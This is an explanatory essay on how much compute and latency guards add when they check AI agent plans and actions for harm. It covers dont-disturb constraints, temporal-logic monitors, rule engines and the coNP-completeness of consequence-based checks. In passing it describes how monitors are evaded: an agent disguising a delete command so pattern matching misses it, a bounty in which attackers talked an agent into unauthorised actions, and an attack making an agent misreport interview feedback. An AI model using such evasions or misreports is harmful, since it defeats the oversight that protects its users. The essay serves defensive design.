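# The runtime cost of checking agent plans for harmful consequences

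## What checking a plan involves and how its cost is counted

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending requests to websites. Some of these actions cause irreversible damage, so developers often add a guard, which is any component outside the agent that inspects its plans or actions and can block them. Engineers also call this a guardrail, monitor, classifier or reviewer. The runtime cost of a guard includes the time the agent spends waiting, the money spent on extra computation, and the harmless work the guard sometimes blocks. This cost depends mainly on what the guard's designers count as harm. Matching a command against a list of forbidden commands is quick, but no known method can quickly determine the consequences of a long plan in every case.

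Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from automated planning, a branch of AI decades older than language models.

### A plan to free disk space

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, imagined a user asking a software agent to bring a disk below 90% full. The agent succeeds, but the user then discovers that it deleted irreplaceable files without backing them up. The example can be reduced to a single file, thesis.tex, and written in a few lines.

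A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. At the start only one fact holds: thesis.tex is on the disk. An action turns one state into another. Its precondition is whatever must hold before it can run, and its effects are the facts it makes true or false. The agent has two actions:

| Action | Precondition | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy thesis.tex to tape | thesis.tex is on the disk | thesis.tex is on tape | nothing |
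| Delete thesis.tex | thesis.tex is on the disk | the disk is below 90% full | thesis.tex is on the disk |

A plan is a sequence of actions that an agent intends to carry out to reach a goal, here a disk less than 90% full. Deleting thesis.tex straight away is one plan, and copying it to tape before deleting it is another. Both achieve the goal equally well, but they differ in whether they satisfy a harm constraint, which is a condition that a plan must not violate. The constraint Weld and Etzioni used, written in their own small rule language, amounts to requiring that every file be either on tape or still on the disk. Deleting thesis.tex straight away violates this constraint because the file is then in neither place. Copying it first satisfies the constraint throughout, since the file is already on tape when it is deleted from the disk.

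Designers can also state a harm constraint over actions or over what a plan causes, rather than over states. A constraint over actions might forbid the agent to delete any .tex file. This is easier to check, because it does not require information about what is on the tape, but it blocks the harmless plan along with the harmful one. To check a constraint over what a plan causes, the guard has to compare what happens with what would have happened if the agent had left out some action.

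The example is simple because it uses the standard assumptions of classical planning, which Weld and Etzioni explicitly adopted: the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, only the agent changes the world, and every action has predictable effects. On a real machine, however, another program may fill the disk during the copy, or the tape may be unreadable.

### Finding a plan and verifying one

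Finding a plan means searching for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, while plan verification means deciding whether an existing sequence meets stated conditions. In *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*, Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024) describe how hard each task is under several planning formalisms. In classical planning, the two differ very widely in difficulty.

Verification is simulation. The checker starts from the initial state $s$ and takes the plan's actions in order. For each action $a$ it confirms that the precondition holds in $s$, then computes the next state by removing the facts that $a$ makes false and adding those it makes true:

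$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

The checker then tests whether the last state satisfies the goal. A harm constraint over states adds one more test after each action. If the plan has $n$ actions and each step examines at most $m$ facts, checking the plan takes on the order of $n \times m$ operations. Lin and colleagues treat this result as obvious, and existing plan-checking programs such as VAL rely on it.

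Finding a plan offers no such shortcut. With $m$ facts, each true or false, there are $2^m$ possible states, which for 30 facts is already more than a billion. The shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Planning*, present the classic result, which Tom Bylander proved in 1994: deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. (There is a catch here for verification too. Its cost is modest relative to the length of the plan, and the plan itself can be enormous.)

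Verification can be computationally hard too. In hierarchical planning, a plan must also follow from a prescribed way of breaking large tasks into smaller ones, and Lin and colleagues report that checking a given plan is then NP-complete. Simulating the plan is as easy as before, but the extra condition makes checking hard because the checker cannot verify it just by looking at the states the plan passes through.

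### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the size of the input.

P contains the questions that some method can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Verifying a classical plan is in P. NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, give the example of Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Similarly, a plan can prove that a goal is reachable within some modest number of actions, and a computer can check that proof by simulating the plan.

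coNP is the mirror image of NP: here the "no" answers have short proofs. Suppose an agent's developer wants to confirm that a plan is the shortest possible. One shorter plan is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it means ruling out every shorter sequence of actions. Lin and colleagues show that this question is coNP-complete for classical planning. Some definitions of harm by causation lead to questions of the same form.

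PSPACE contains every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Searching for a plan is in PSPACE because a program can guess one action at a time and store only the current state. Every question in P, NP or coNP is also in PSPACE. The "complete" questions in a class are its hardest, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every other question in the class.

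All claims of hardness here rely on the conjecture that P does not equal NP. If it is true, no coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete problem can be solved in polynomial time. On 28 November 2026, Basu and Sabin reported that most computer scientists believe the conjecture, which nobody had publicly proved or disproved by then.

Theorists used to make a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a central NP-complete problem called 3-SAT requires time that grows exponentially with the number of variables, $n$. (3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, called clauses, on three variables each.) *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a method whose running time grows more slowly than $2^{cn}$ for every $c$ greater than zero. So "coNP-complete" still implies that no polynomial-time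 method is known, but it no longer suggests that the problem needs exponential time. Little has changed in practice. Szeider's *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* calculates that a parallel algorithm from OpenAI is an exhaustive search unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

A worst-case result describes the hardest input of each size. An upper limit, such as the one for verification by simulation, therefore holds for every plan. A hardness result means that no fast method handles all inputs, unless the conjectures are wrong, but it does not show how often hard inputs occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives satisfiability, the general problem behind 3-SAT, as a standard example of a problem that is hard in general but quick to solve on many instances of practical interest.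 Similarly, *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* reports that in many planning domains, a polynomial-time method can decide whether a plan exists.

A method's complexity class also doesn't determine how many steps it takes on a plan of a given size. A method that needs $2^{1000} \times n$ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use. Trying every subset of a plan's actions takes exponential time, but a plan of ten actions has only 1,024 subsets.

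### How a language-model agent acts

A classical planner produces a finished plan, whereas agents built on language models mostly work in a loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes this loop in the documentation for its agent software. The model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools it may use. It replies with text, tool calls, or both. A tool call is a single action on the outside world, such as a shell command or a web request. The software runs the calls and returns the results to the model, which uses them to produce its next reply. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool.

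One of the documentation's examples is a request to fix the failing tests in a file. The model first runs the tests and gets three failures. Next it reads the source file and the test file. Then it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they pass. That makes five tool calls in three rounds, followed by a closing message. A larger job can take dozens of calls, with the model adjusting after each result. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle in the Copilot agent, where each round makes exactly one model call with the full conversation history as input.

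In such a loop the plan often does not exist in advance. The model could not have specified its edit before it read the failures. Likewise, an agent told to free disk space would probably begin by listing the largest files, and could choose what to delete only after seeing the list. A guard that needs the whole plan must either make the agent write one first and hold the agent to it, or judge each action only against what has happened so far.

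### Where a guard can act

The earliest thing a guard can check is the user's request. This check runs once per task, but it has very little information to use. "Free some disk space" is a harmless request, and the harm in the example came entirely from how the agent carried it out.

A guard that checks the whole plan has the most information. It can detect that a deletion comes before the copy that would have made it safe, and it can reject the plan before any step runs. But it needs a plan to check and a reasonably accurate description of the starting state.

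Checking before each action suits the loop better. In Anthropic's software, a developer can attach code called a hook that runs before a tool call and can modify or block it. Developers can also list tools that run without asking and tools that never run, or have the agent ask a person for approval. When a call is blocked, the model receives the rejection in place of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. But the harm may not be visible in any single action. Whether deleting thesis.tex is harmful depends on whether an earlier action copied the file, and a guard that inspects only the delete command cannot detect that.

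Hooks can also run after a tool returns. By then any deletion has already happened, so a check can only raise an alarm, start a repair or prevent the next step. Anthropic's software, for example, compares spending with a set limit only after each model response arrives, so an agent can exceed the limit by the price of one response, or by more if helper agents are still running. Checking afterwards is tolerable when the result is a small overspend, but not for many deletions.

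### What to count

Latency is the waiting time a check adds. Researchers report it per check, per step or per task, and figures reported differently can't be compared until they are converted to a common basis. The latency ratio is the agent's running time with a guard divided by its running time without one.

Language-model providers charge by the token, a unit of text of roughly a word or less. A guard that is itself a language model therefore adds to the bill at every check, while one made of ordinary code does not. Anthropic's hooks, for example, run outside the model's context, the text it works from, and take up no room there. The basic usage figure in the same software covers only the main loop, so a cost estimate based on it would leave out a reviewer that runs as a separate helper agent.

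Human interruptions should be counted separately. An approval prompt uses almost no computation, but the agent may sit idle until someone responds, and the person loses time too.

The last cost is harmless work that the guard blocks, measured by the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless actions or tasks blocked. A rate that looks small per action can be large per task. If a guard wrongly blocks 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block in a harmless task of 50 actions is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. Every cost figure also needs the miss rate beside it, the share of harmful actions that the guard lets through, because a guard that approves everything has almost no runtime cost.

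For latency the basic sum is short:

$$\text{added time} = \text{number of checked actions} \times \text{time per check}$$

Suppose a task of 50 actions takes ten minutes without a guard. If each check takes two milliseconds, the guard adds a tenth of a second, which no one will notice. If each check takes two seconds, it adds 100 seconds, and the latency ratio is about 1.17. A developer who finds that too slow can make each check faster or check fewer actions.

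The actual delay can differ from this sum if checks overlap or take different lengths of time. Anthropic's software can run read-only calls in parallel, so their checks may overlap, but it runs calls that change files one at a time, and those are the calls that most need checking. The time per check can also grow during a task if the guard rereads the history at each step. If a check takes one second plus 0.05 seconds for every action so far, including the one under review, fifty actions add about 114 seconds and a hundred add about 353, so doubling the number of actions roughly triples the delay. Each blocked call adds more delay because the model needs at least one more round to respond to the rejection.

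## The case that checking is cheap: harm written as rules

If designers write down in advance which changes count as harm, a guard only has to compare each action with what they wrote. Weld and Etzioni argued this in 1994, and they chose their definition of harm partly because a program could test it quickly. Engineers who build guards for language-model agents now make the same argument and report checking times in milliseconds.

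### Dont-disturb and restore

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint. The stricter one, dont-disturb, forbids the agent to create any new violation of a condition. Write $W_0$ for the state at the start and $W_j$ for the state after the $j$-th action. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every choice $\theta$ of objects for the variables in $C$,

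$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

where $\models$ means that the condition holds in that state. In the disk example, $C$ is "file $f$ is on tape or on the disk". Thesis.tex meets this condition at the start, so it must still meet it after every action.

The "if" exempts damage that was there before the agent started. Suppose the condition is that nobody else can read a certain user's files, and one of them is already readable. The agent doesn't have to fix that file, but it must not expose any others. An agent can therefore comply with any set of dont-disturb constraints by doing nothing, even if the conditions contradict one another. This makes it unnecessary to check whether the constraints are consistent before checking plans, which no algorithm can do in every case for ordinary constraints.

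Restore is weaker than dont-disturb, because the agent may break the condition along the way as long as it holds again at the end. For example, an agent searching through compressed mail files may decompress them if it compresses them again afterwards. The user's goal overrides a restore constraint but not a dont-disturb constraint. The agent therefore refuses to free disk space if the only way is to delete a thesis that has no backup, but it will leave a file uncompressed if that is the only way to carry out a request.

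### The violation test

The test runs while a planner is building the plan. Each time the planner considers adding an action, it compares every effect of that action with every constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint is "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the condition is "Q is false".

For deleting thesis.tex, the computed condition is "thesis.tex is not on tape". The planner now has four possible responses:

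- Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action makes nothing worse and can stay. This fails here, because thesis.tex is on the disk at the start.
- Confront: if the action has the effect only in certain circumstances, the planner can arrange for those circumstances not to hold. A delete command that erased files only when a "purge" setting was on would be safe once the agent had turned the setting off. The command in the example always deletes, so this fails too.
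- Evade: the planner adds a step that makes the computed condition false. Here that means copying thesis.tex to tape before deleting it.
- Refuse: the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

One test takes $O(ec)$ time, where $e$ is the number of literals in the action's effects and $c$ the number in the constraint. (A literal is a single fact or its negation, such as "thesis.tex is not on tape".) Take a plan of 40 actions with three effects each and a list of ten constraints with four literals each. Testing everything against everything needs about

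$$40 \times 3 \times 10 \times 4 = 4{,}800$$

comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a millisecond. Doubling the length of the plan doubles the count.

The responses are also fast. Refusing takes constant time, and disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state. The larger risk is that ruling out an action may leave only long plans, or none, and the planner may then search for much longer or never stop. A guard that receives a finished plan avoids this risk. It simulates the plan, checks each computed condition against the current state, and rejects the plan if any condition holds. For a restore constraint, it only has to compare the last state with the first and with the goal.

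If the plan does not yet specify which file an action will delete, the test may report a conflict that would never arise. Weld and Etzioni accepted these false alarms because they believed an exact test would take exponential time in the worst case.

### The alternatives they rejected

They also considered richer definitions of harm. A utility function gives every state of the world a score, so it can express that losing a thesis is worse than losing a shopping list, which their constraints cannot. But it turns planning into optimisation: the agent has to find the best plan rather than any acceptable one, and in the worst case it must examine every plan. They ran into the same problem when they sketched a constraint on wasting resources. An agent told to use as little of a resource as possible may have to compare all the plans that reach the goal.

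The other candidate was a general temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at different times. Before each action, the agent would have to prove that the action was harmless. Weld and Etzioni called this elegant but computationally intractable. Their own method limits what a rule can express so that reasoning about harm takes little computation.

### Rules about order

Dont-disturb constraints apply to states, so they cannot directly express a rule that depends on earlier events, such as "never send an email before someone has approved it". A designer could add an "approved" fact to the state and write the rule in terms of that, but with many such rules, keeping track of the added facts becomes substantial work.

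Temporal logic came back into use here in a restricted form. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out a version for sequences that end, as an agent's task does. Its formulas combine simple statements with operators such as "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until" ($\mathsf{U}$). The email rule becomes

$$(\neg \mathit{send} \; \mathsf{U} \; \mathit{approve}) \lor \Box \neg \mathit{send}$$

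The agent either sends no email until an approval arrives, or never sends any. The second option is needed because "until" requires the approval to arrive eventually, and a task that involves no email should not fail for lack of approval.

Reasoning about such formulas in general is hard. Deciding whether any sequence at all satisfies a given formula is PSPACE-complete, like finding a plan, and De Giacomo and Vardi prove the hardness by encoding an entire planning problem as a formula. A guard has an easier task, because it needs to follow only the one sequence that the agent produces. It can do this with an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states and a table giving the next state for each event. The automaton for the email rule has three states:

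| Current state | After an approval | After sending an email | After anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Before each action, the guard looks up the next state and blocks the action if that state is "violated". It stores only the current state, so the check takes as long at step 500 as at step 5. In this version, one approval covers all later emails. To require a new approval for each email, the designer changes one entry so that sending from "approved" leads back to "waiting".

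Someone has to build the automaton first, and that can be very expensive. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, do it in two steps. The first step turns the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, in which one event may lead to several states at once. Its size is at most exponential in the length of the formula. The second step makes it deterministic by treating each set of states as a single new state, which costs another exponential. For a formula of length $n$ the result can have as many as

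$$2^{2^{O(n)}}$$

states. Such a function grows extremely fast: $2^{2^3}$ is 256, and $2^{2^5}$ is more than four billion.

The argument that checking takes little compute depends on $n$ being the length of the rule, not of the plan. The designer builds the automaton once, before the agent starts, and every action then takes one lookup. *DeepDFA* (2026) also describes automata as often quite small in practice. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, show that rules written entirely about the past, such as "Every email has an approval somewhere before it", save one of the two exponentials. The designer has to write them that way from the start, however, because translating an existing formula into the past form itself takes a lot of computation. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), similarly restricts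 its rules to what tools have already returned.

Large rule sets can take too long to process. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, extracted rules from the logs of real business processes, joined each process's rules into one long formula, and checked recorded sequences of events against it. The automaton method finished 2,621 of 3,637 cases (72%) within the limit of three minutes per case. Almost all the failures happened while the program was building the automaton, which took more than 90% of the total time. When the method finished, it took a median of a hundredth of a second for a whole sequence, using the quicker of two construction programs.

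A technique called progression avoids construction. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into whatever remains to be satisfied. An approval turns the email rule into "true", a premature email turns it into "false", and any other event leaves it unchanged. Winkler and colleagues finished 97% of the same cases this way, at a median of 0.19 seconds. The rewritten rule can double in size at every step in the worst case, but they found this rarely happened. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) recommends progression for language models because an operator can add or remove a rule during a run without rebuilding anything.

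These monitors also do more than many guards need, because after every event they check whether any continuation could still satisfy or break the whole formula. A guard can instead keep a separate small automaton for each rule and advance all of them at each action, so their sizes add up instead of multiplying. However, the guard then gets no early warning when the agent could still satisfy each rule separately but no longer all of them together.

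### Rule engines for language-model agents

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, describe a small language for rules that a guard enforces while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. A rule to protect the thesis might look like this:

```
rule @keep_tex_files
trigger
    ShellCommand
check
    deletes_tex_file
    !copied_to_tape
enforce
    stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here any shell command. The checks are ordinary Python functions, and the rule fires only if they all return true. They can take the agent's history as input, so the second check can look for an earlier copy. The enforcement can stop the task, ask a person, run a prepared action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

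Wang and colleagues found that parsing a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds. For agents that write and run code, evaluating the checks took an average of 2.8 milliseconds, and a whole run took 25.4 seconds. For embodied agents, which controlled a robot arm, the figures were 1.1 milliseconds and 9.8 seconds. If a coding agent triggered ten evaluations in one run, they would add about 0.1% to the run time. This estimate excludes enforcement, which can involve waiting for a person or a language model.

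A short list of rules can also cover many situations. The same team wrote 25 rules for 750 risky coding scenarios. In a household simulation, a single rule about pouring liquids applied to 96 scenarios.

Engineers have other reasons to prefer such rules. The same action in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict, and *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that without this property nobody could verify an audit log or state a guarantee of compliance. Persuasion also cannot change the result of a fixed comparison. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a $5,000 bounty offered to anyone who could talk an agent into unauthorised actions. Attackers succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time when the rules were permissive. When the rules were restrictive, a comparable group of attackers failed in all 879 attempts. The test slightly favours the rules, since a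 strict enough policy stops attacks by permitting very little, but it shows that clever wording alone did not get past them.

The bounty tested the Open Agent Passport, a specification for permission checks before each tool call. An agent carries a signed credential listing what it may do and within what limits, such as a maximum payment. The guard verifies the signature, confirms that the action is on the list, compares the parameters with the limits, and signs a record of its decision. Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds over 1,000 decisions for the work on the server, excluding the network round trip. Checking on the local machine took 174 milliseconds. The rule conditions are only comparisons and membership tests, so the guard's other steps probably take most of this time.

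Other engines from 2026 differ mainly in what they check actions against. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) compares each action with 170 written rules and 42 risk patterns. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) checks a proposed change to cloud infrastructure against the true state of the system. A command to shut down a server can be correctly formed and within the agent's permissions but still be a disaster if that server runs a critical database. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) enforces rules about order with an automaton that also stores what earlier tool calls returned. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, Sapien can require the agent to read the transaction history first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in it.

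The following table converts the reported times to a task with 50 checked actions.

| Engine | Reported by | Time per check | Over 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust, core rules only | Yang | under 1 ms | under 0.05 s |
| AgentSpec, coding agents | Wang and colleagues | 2.8 ms | 0.14 s |
| Sovereign Agentic Loops | He and Yu | 12.4 ms | 0.6 s |
| Sapien, with interception and logging | Tiffany and colleagues | about 15–45 ms | 0.8–2.3 s |
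| Open Agent Passport, server side | Uchibeke | 53 ms | 2.7 s |

The designers timed their own engines on different machines, and they did not all measure the same things, so the order of the rows means little. But even the slowest engine adds less than half a percent to the running time of a ten-minute task. In Sapien, the rule check itself takes less than a millisecond, and the rest of the added time goes to intercepting and logging the call.

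### Who writes the rules

These times don't include writing the rules, which a person can do once for an agent with a narrow job. Rules for a general-purpose agent are harder to write because the same action may be right in one task and wrong in another. For example, sending money is part of issuing a refund but not of summarising an inbox. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task, based only on the user's request and the tool descriptions, so that text the agent reads later cannot influence the policy.

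Writing a policy takes far longer than checking against it. On a benchmark of 108 long office and software tasks, Tiffany and colleagues measured an average of 148 seconds to generate a policy. A task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, a latency ratio of about 1.24. The agent, which can read its policy, needed fewer rounds to finish, and this kept the ratio from being higher. On a benchmark of short tasks, writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds, depending on the model, while the whole task took 12 to 62 seconds without a guard.

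*VIGIL* (2026) reports the same imbalance on a smaller scale. Its guard enforces the written instructions that come with an agent's "skills", which are reusable packages for particular jobs. The guard added 4.38 seconds per run on average, and 92.5% of that time went to a single model call that translated the instructions into formal rules. The added time did not grow with the length of the run, and an operator can store and reuse the translated rules. Sapien's policies are harder to reuse because each applies to one request, although its designers suggest keeping templates for similar tasks.

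### Effects that nobody listed

The main objection is that a rule can react only to effects that someone has listed. Weld and Etzioni's method requires every action's description to state every change the action makes, including indirect ones. They called this requirement unpalatable, though standard in planning at the time. Suppose the agent frees disk space by deleting a folder of images that thesis.tex needs in order to print. If the description of the delete command doesn't mention documents that depend on a file, the tape rule never fires, even though the thesis left on the disk can no longer be printed.

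Agents that run shell commands are harder to check with rules, because a command can start a script and the script can do almost anything. Yang points out that simple pattern matching fails if an agent stores the name of the delete command in a variable and then runs the variable. AgentTrust unpacks nine kinds of disguise before it compares anything, but this helps only with the kinds its designer anticipated. AgentSpec had simpler gaps. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write the rules, some of them protected only the system files mentioned in the examples and let the agent delete similar ones. Another rule, about what is safe to heat on a stove, did not cover a kettle full of wine.

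Harm can also lie in the content of a permitted action. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and asked which attacks the policy would still allow. On the long tasks, 84% of the attacks that got through depended on meaning, which no fixed comparison could assess. In one attack in their test set, an agent compiling interview feedback reports a rejected candidate as a strong hire. The user asked for the summary, so a rule about tools and file names would not block it.

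One reply from defenders of rules is to keep adding to the list. With 1,000 constraints instead of ten, the 40-action plan needs 480,000 comparisons, which still take only a small fraction of a second. Another is to permit only what is listed. The Open Agent Passport denies any type of action missing from the agent's credential, so a forgotten entry blocks work instead of causing damage. This does not help when a permitted action has an effect that nobody foresaw, and Uchibeke explicitly excludes such side effects from what the system protects against. A third reply is to give agents narrower tools, as Tiffany and colleagues recommend. This works well for payments but less well for programming. A checker can see the effect of a payment tool from its arguments, a recipient and an amount, but it cannot do the same for a tool that runs arbitrary code.

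The best reply, and I think the decisive one against exact methods, is that they need the same information. If the descriptions of a plan's actions leave out the images, a program that computes the plan's consequences from them will also miss the broken thesis, however long it runs. The two approaches still differ, because some definitions of harm are hard to check even with a complete list of effects. The do-no-harm principle, for example, makes a plan impermissible if leaving out some of its actions would have avoided a harm present at the end. Applying it means comparing the plan with versions that omit some of its actions, and that check is coNP-complete.

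## The case that checking is intractable: harm as what a plan causes

A guard that tests rules can detect that thesis.tex is missing when a plan ends, but it can't determine whether the plan caused the loss. Suppose the agent deletes the file at 11 p.m., but a scheduled job would have wiped the disk at midnight anyway. To distinguish this case from one where the agent alone destroyed the file, a checker has to determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and there may be a great many alternative actions to consider.

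In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) turned several principles from moral philosophy into exact tests on plans and proved how hard each test is to compute. Checking a plan against a ban on certain actions takes time proportional to the plan's length. For every principle they studied that depends on consequences, the check is coNP-complete or PSPACE-complete.

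### Six principles for judging a plan

Lindner and colleagues extend the kind of planning model used in the disk example. An action can have conditional effects, which occur only in certain states. Outside events, like the midnight wipe, happen at fixed times whatever the agent does. A function $u$ assigns a number to every action and fact, with negative numbers for bad ones. A harm is a fact with a negative number. The designer sets the numbers for actions and facts separately, so an action can count as neutral even if its effects are bad.

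The principles apply to a plan with actions $a_0, \ldots, a_{n-1}$:

- Deontological principle: no action in the plan is bad in itself, so $u(a_i) \geq 0$ for every $i$.
- Utilitarian principle: the agent could not have reached a better state than the one the plan ends in. The value of a state is the sum of the values of its facts.
- Do-no-harm principle: every harm present at the end would still be there if the agent had left out any of the plan's actions, in any combination.
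- Asimovian principle, after Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics: every harm present at the end would be there under any other plan too, including plans with entirely different actions.
- Do-no-instrumental-harm principle: no harm present at the end was a means to the goal. Harm as a side effect is acceptable.
- Principle of double effect: the plan satisfies both the deontological and the do-no-instrumental-harm principles, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a positive value overall.

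Lindner and colleagues apply these definitions to two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. In one version, a bystander can throw a switch that sends the tram onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to push a big man off a footbridge into its path.

| Principle | Throwing the switch | Pushing the man |
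|---|---|---|
| Deontological | permissible | impermissible |
| Utilitarian | permissible | permissible |
| Do-no-harm | impermissible | impermissible |
| Asimovian | impermissible | impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | permissible | impermissible |
| Double effect | permissible | impermissible |

Doing nothing satisfies do-no-harm in both versions because there are no actions to leave out. It violates the Asimovian principle because acting would have saved the five, so that principle leaves the bystander no permissible option.

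Do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle also give different results for the midnight wipe. Do-no-harm allows the agent to delete thesis.tex at eleven o'clock, because the file would be lost at midnight even without that deletion. The Asimovian principle forbids the deletion if the agent could have copied the file to tape.

Weld and Etzioni's constraints forbid different plans than do-no-harm does. Suppose thesis.tex is missing at the start, and the agent recovers it and later deletes it again. A dont-disturb constraint permits this because it covers only files that were safe at the start. Do-no-harm forbids it because the file would exist without the last deletion. Do-no-harm permits damage that the agent repairs before the end, but dont-disturb forbids it. To make do-no-harm forbid such damage too, a designer can add a fact that becomes true when the damage occurs and stays true afterwards.

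### Why single omissions are not enough

Do-no-harm considers every sub-plan, meaning every version of the plan with some subset of its actions left out. Leaving out one action at a time would take only $n$ extra simulations for a plan of $n$ actions, but it would miss cases where two actions would each have caused the harm without the other. Suppose a plan deletes thesis.tex and later deletes the folder containing it. If the agent skips only one deletion, the other still destroys the thesis, so the thesis survives only if the agent skips both. If leaving out an action makes a later one impossible, the checker skips that one too and continues with the rest of the plan. Otherwise the simulation of many sub-plans would stop too early to show whether the harm still occurs.

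The check still often ends early. The checker simulates the full plan once, and if no harm is present at the end, the plan passes. If harm is present, the checker can try leaving out some obvious sets of actions, such as all of them, and reject the plan as soon as one omission removes the harm. The list of omitted actions is then a short proof that the plan is impermissible, and anyone can confirm it with a single simulation.

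Checking is slow when a plan ends in a harm it did not cause. To approve the plan, the checker has to establish that leaving out some of its actions, in any combination, would not have prevented the harm, and nobody knows a general way to prove that briefly. A more cautious checker could reject every plan that ends in a harm, which takes only one simulation. But if the user had lost a file before the agent started, this checker would block every plan that did not recover it, including a plan to do nothing.

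### The reduction from 3SAT

Lindner and colleagues prove that the slow case is hard by a reduction from 3SAT. They show how to turn any 3SAT problem into a plan, so a fast plan checker would also solve 3SAT quickly. Their facts and actions are abstract, but the construction can also be told as a story about the thesis.

The machine has switches $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, all off at the start, one for each variable in the 3SAT problem. It also has one test for each clause, and no test has passed yet. The thesis has no backup, and lacking a backup is the harm. The plan runs these actions in order:

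1. $V_1, \ldots, V_n$: action $V_i$ turns on switch $x_i$.
2. $C_1, \ldots, C_m$: action $C_j$ marks test $j$ as passed if at least one of the clause's three conditions on the switches holds.
3. $G$: this action reaches the plan's goal and, if every test has passed, also makes a backup.
4. $B$: this action deletes any backup.

The plan always ends without a backup. To avoid this by skipping actions, the agent would have to skip $B$. A backup would then exist only if every test had passed, which depends on the switches. Skipping $V_i$ leaves $x_i$ off, so choosing which of the $V$ actions to skip amounts to choosing a value for every variable. Skipping a $C$ action or $G$ never helps. The agent can therefore avoid the harm by skipping actions if and only if some choice of values satisfies all the clauses.

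A small example with three switches and two tests shows how this defeats a simple search. Test 1 passes if at least one switch is off. Test 2 passes if $x_1$ is on, $x_2$ is on or $x_3$ is off. The full plan turns every switch on, so test 1 fails and $G$ makes no backup. Leaving out any one of the plan's seven actions still leaves the thesis without a backup at the end. If the agent leaves out only $V_1$, $V_2$ or $V_3$, both tests pass, but $B$ then deletes the new backup. If it leaves out only $B$, nothing changes, because there was no backup to delete. The agent has to leave out both $B$ and one of $V_1$, $V_2$ or $V_3$.

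The reduction shows that recognising impermissible plans is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Recognising permissible plans is therefore coNP-hard. Since every impermissible plan also has a short proof of its impermissibility, the do-no-harm check is coNP-complete. (The printed proof contains two slips. It has $G$ set the fact $b$, which corresponds to the backup here, to its harmful value, whereas the argument works only with the harmless one. It also concludes that impermissibility is "co-NP-hard" instead of NP-hard. The theorem stands once both are corrected.)

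### How the number of sub-plans grows

The obvious method is to simulate every sub-plan. A plan of $n$ actions has $2^n$ of them, counting the plan itself, so each further action doubles the work. At one microsecond per sub-plan, which is optimistic for a long plan, the times are:

| Actions in the plan | Sub-plans | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond |
| 20 | about a million | 1 second |
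| 40 | about $10^{12}$ | 13 days |
| 50 | about $10^{15}$ | 36 years |

For comparison, testing a plan of 40 actions against ten of Weld and Etzioni's constraints took 4,800 comparisons. Faster hardware helps little, because a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more actions in the same time. Programs that solve 3SAT and similar problems often avoid most of this search, though how much that helps with real agents is a separate question.

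### Harm as a means

For the do-no-instrumental-harm principle, the checker removes effects instead of actions. A harm is a means to the goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from reaching the goal. Pushing the man violates the principle, because the tram would kill the five if the push did not put him on the track. Throwing the switch does not violate it, because the five would survive even if the tram did not kill the person on the side track.

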